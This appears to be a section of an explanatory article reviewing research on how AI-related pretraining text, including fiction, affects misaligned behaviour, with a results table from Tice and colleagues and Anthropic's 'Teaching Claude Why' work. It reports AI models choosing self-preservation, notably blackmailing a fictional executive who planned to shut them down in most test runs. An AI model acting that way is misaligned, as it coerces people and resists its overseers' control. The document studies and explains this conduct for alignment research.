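The artificial documents covered situations like those in the main set of questions. The researchers wrote no documents for a second set of questions, to check whether the lesson carried over. The last column below shows answers to the main questions after post-training, when the researchers had also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

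| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, second set | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Accounts of misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| The same kind of accounts added in the last 9% of pretraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| The same kind of accounts added in the last 1% of pretraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
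| Accounts of aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Ordinary text about AI apparently made the model worse, since removing most of it cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding accounts of bad AI throughout training raised the rate from 45% to only 51%, and the increase did not appear in the second set of questions. After post-training, the model trained with these added accounts did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early may be easier to correct later.

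When the researchers added the bad examples near the end of pretraining, the harm was greater, carried over to the second set and partly survived post-training. They couldn't fully explain why the timing mattered. They also couldn't afford to train each model several times from different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents described an AI considering the harmful option and its reasons for rejecting it. The filtered training data had hardly any examples of an AI in a dangerous situation, so the model had little guidance when a question put it in one. If this explanation is right, developers don't have to remove *The Terminator* from the training data, provided that the data also includes examples of an AI choosing better.

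Fiction is only part of the text behind these results. The filter looked for villains such as HAL 9000, but it also removed news and technical papers about AI. The added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. The main results don't show how much of the original 45% came from stories.

Tice and colleagues also tried stories on their own in a smaller experiment. They rewrote public domain fiction to include a good AI, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. A second collection had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents. Much of a story describes scenery and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply the example of a loyal companion to a decision about its own shutdown.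 The targeted documents also resembled the test questions, which may account for most of their advantage.

### Claude and the stories about admirable AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more success with fiction. Its researchers were trying to prevent a kind of behaviour they had seen in an earlier experiment. In the best-known scenario, an AI reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the AI down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) noted that several other companies' models did so about 80% of the time or more. The researchers designed the situation to put the models under pressure, so these figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

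*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that training a model on AI-written documents and stories cut the blackmail rate in such tests from 65% to 19%. The documents were about Claude's constitution, which states the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the stories were about AIs that behave admirably.

They also tested stories without the other documents. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction (a token is a word or part of a word) significantly reduced misaligned behaviour compared with a model without this training. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories to the documents about the constitution, which reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

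Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their stories were not about blackmail or similar traps, and that many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The model therefore could not simply have copied a character's answer to the test, which makes their result more interesting. The Next Web, however, reported that the characters in the new training material faced the same kinds of crisis as the models in the tests.

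The researchers had separately trained a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very like the tests. This cut misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but including the AI's ethical reasoning in the examples cut it to about 3%. Fiction may help in the same way, because a narrator can explain a character's reasons and feelings. But the researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They deliberately wrote characters who set healthy boundaries and stay calm under criticism, and they said that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

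According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the company changed several parts of its training, and Haiku 4.5 itself had trained on situations closely resembling the test. Anthropic was also grading its own models, and it warned that its tests could not rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

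Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail is a separate claim with weaker support. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the main source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

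They had some evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, as though it were continuing a story about a different AI. In a smaller model, post-training aimed at alignment reduced the misbehaviour only slightly, so post-training probably hadn't caused it. But pretraining covers nearly everything people have put online. Novels and court reports are full of people who blackmail others to protect themselves, and a model could have learned the behaviour from them even without stories about AIs like HAL.

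The success of the new stories doesn't prove that fiction about evil AI caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. To test Anthropic's explanation, researchers would have to pretrain a model without that fiction, keep the technical papers and the text about human blackmailers, and see whether the model still threatened the executive. Neither group has done this.

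The two groups also disagree about how well stories work on their own. Tice and colleagues used smaller models and asked them to pick one of two answers, while Anthropic's models could read email and act on it. The characters in Anthropic's stories also followed the company's principles and explained themselves, while the new companion in Huckleberry Finn may have had few chances to do so. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

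Stories might change how real AI models behave, whether or not they forecast AI accurately. A story about an AI that lies to survive might help to produce one, even if the writer knew nothing about AI. This effect is limited to machines that learn from human writing, and post-training can weaken or reverse it.

Neither group trained a model on stories about people who become superintelligent, but they could do so with much the same method. They could train one model on stories like *Odd John*, in which superior people kill ordinary ones who get in their way, and another on stories like *Brain Wave*, in which superior people leave ordinary ones to run their own lives. They could then ask both models how an enhanced human should treat everyone else.
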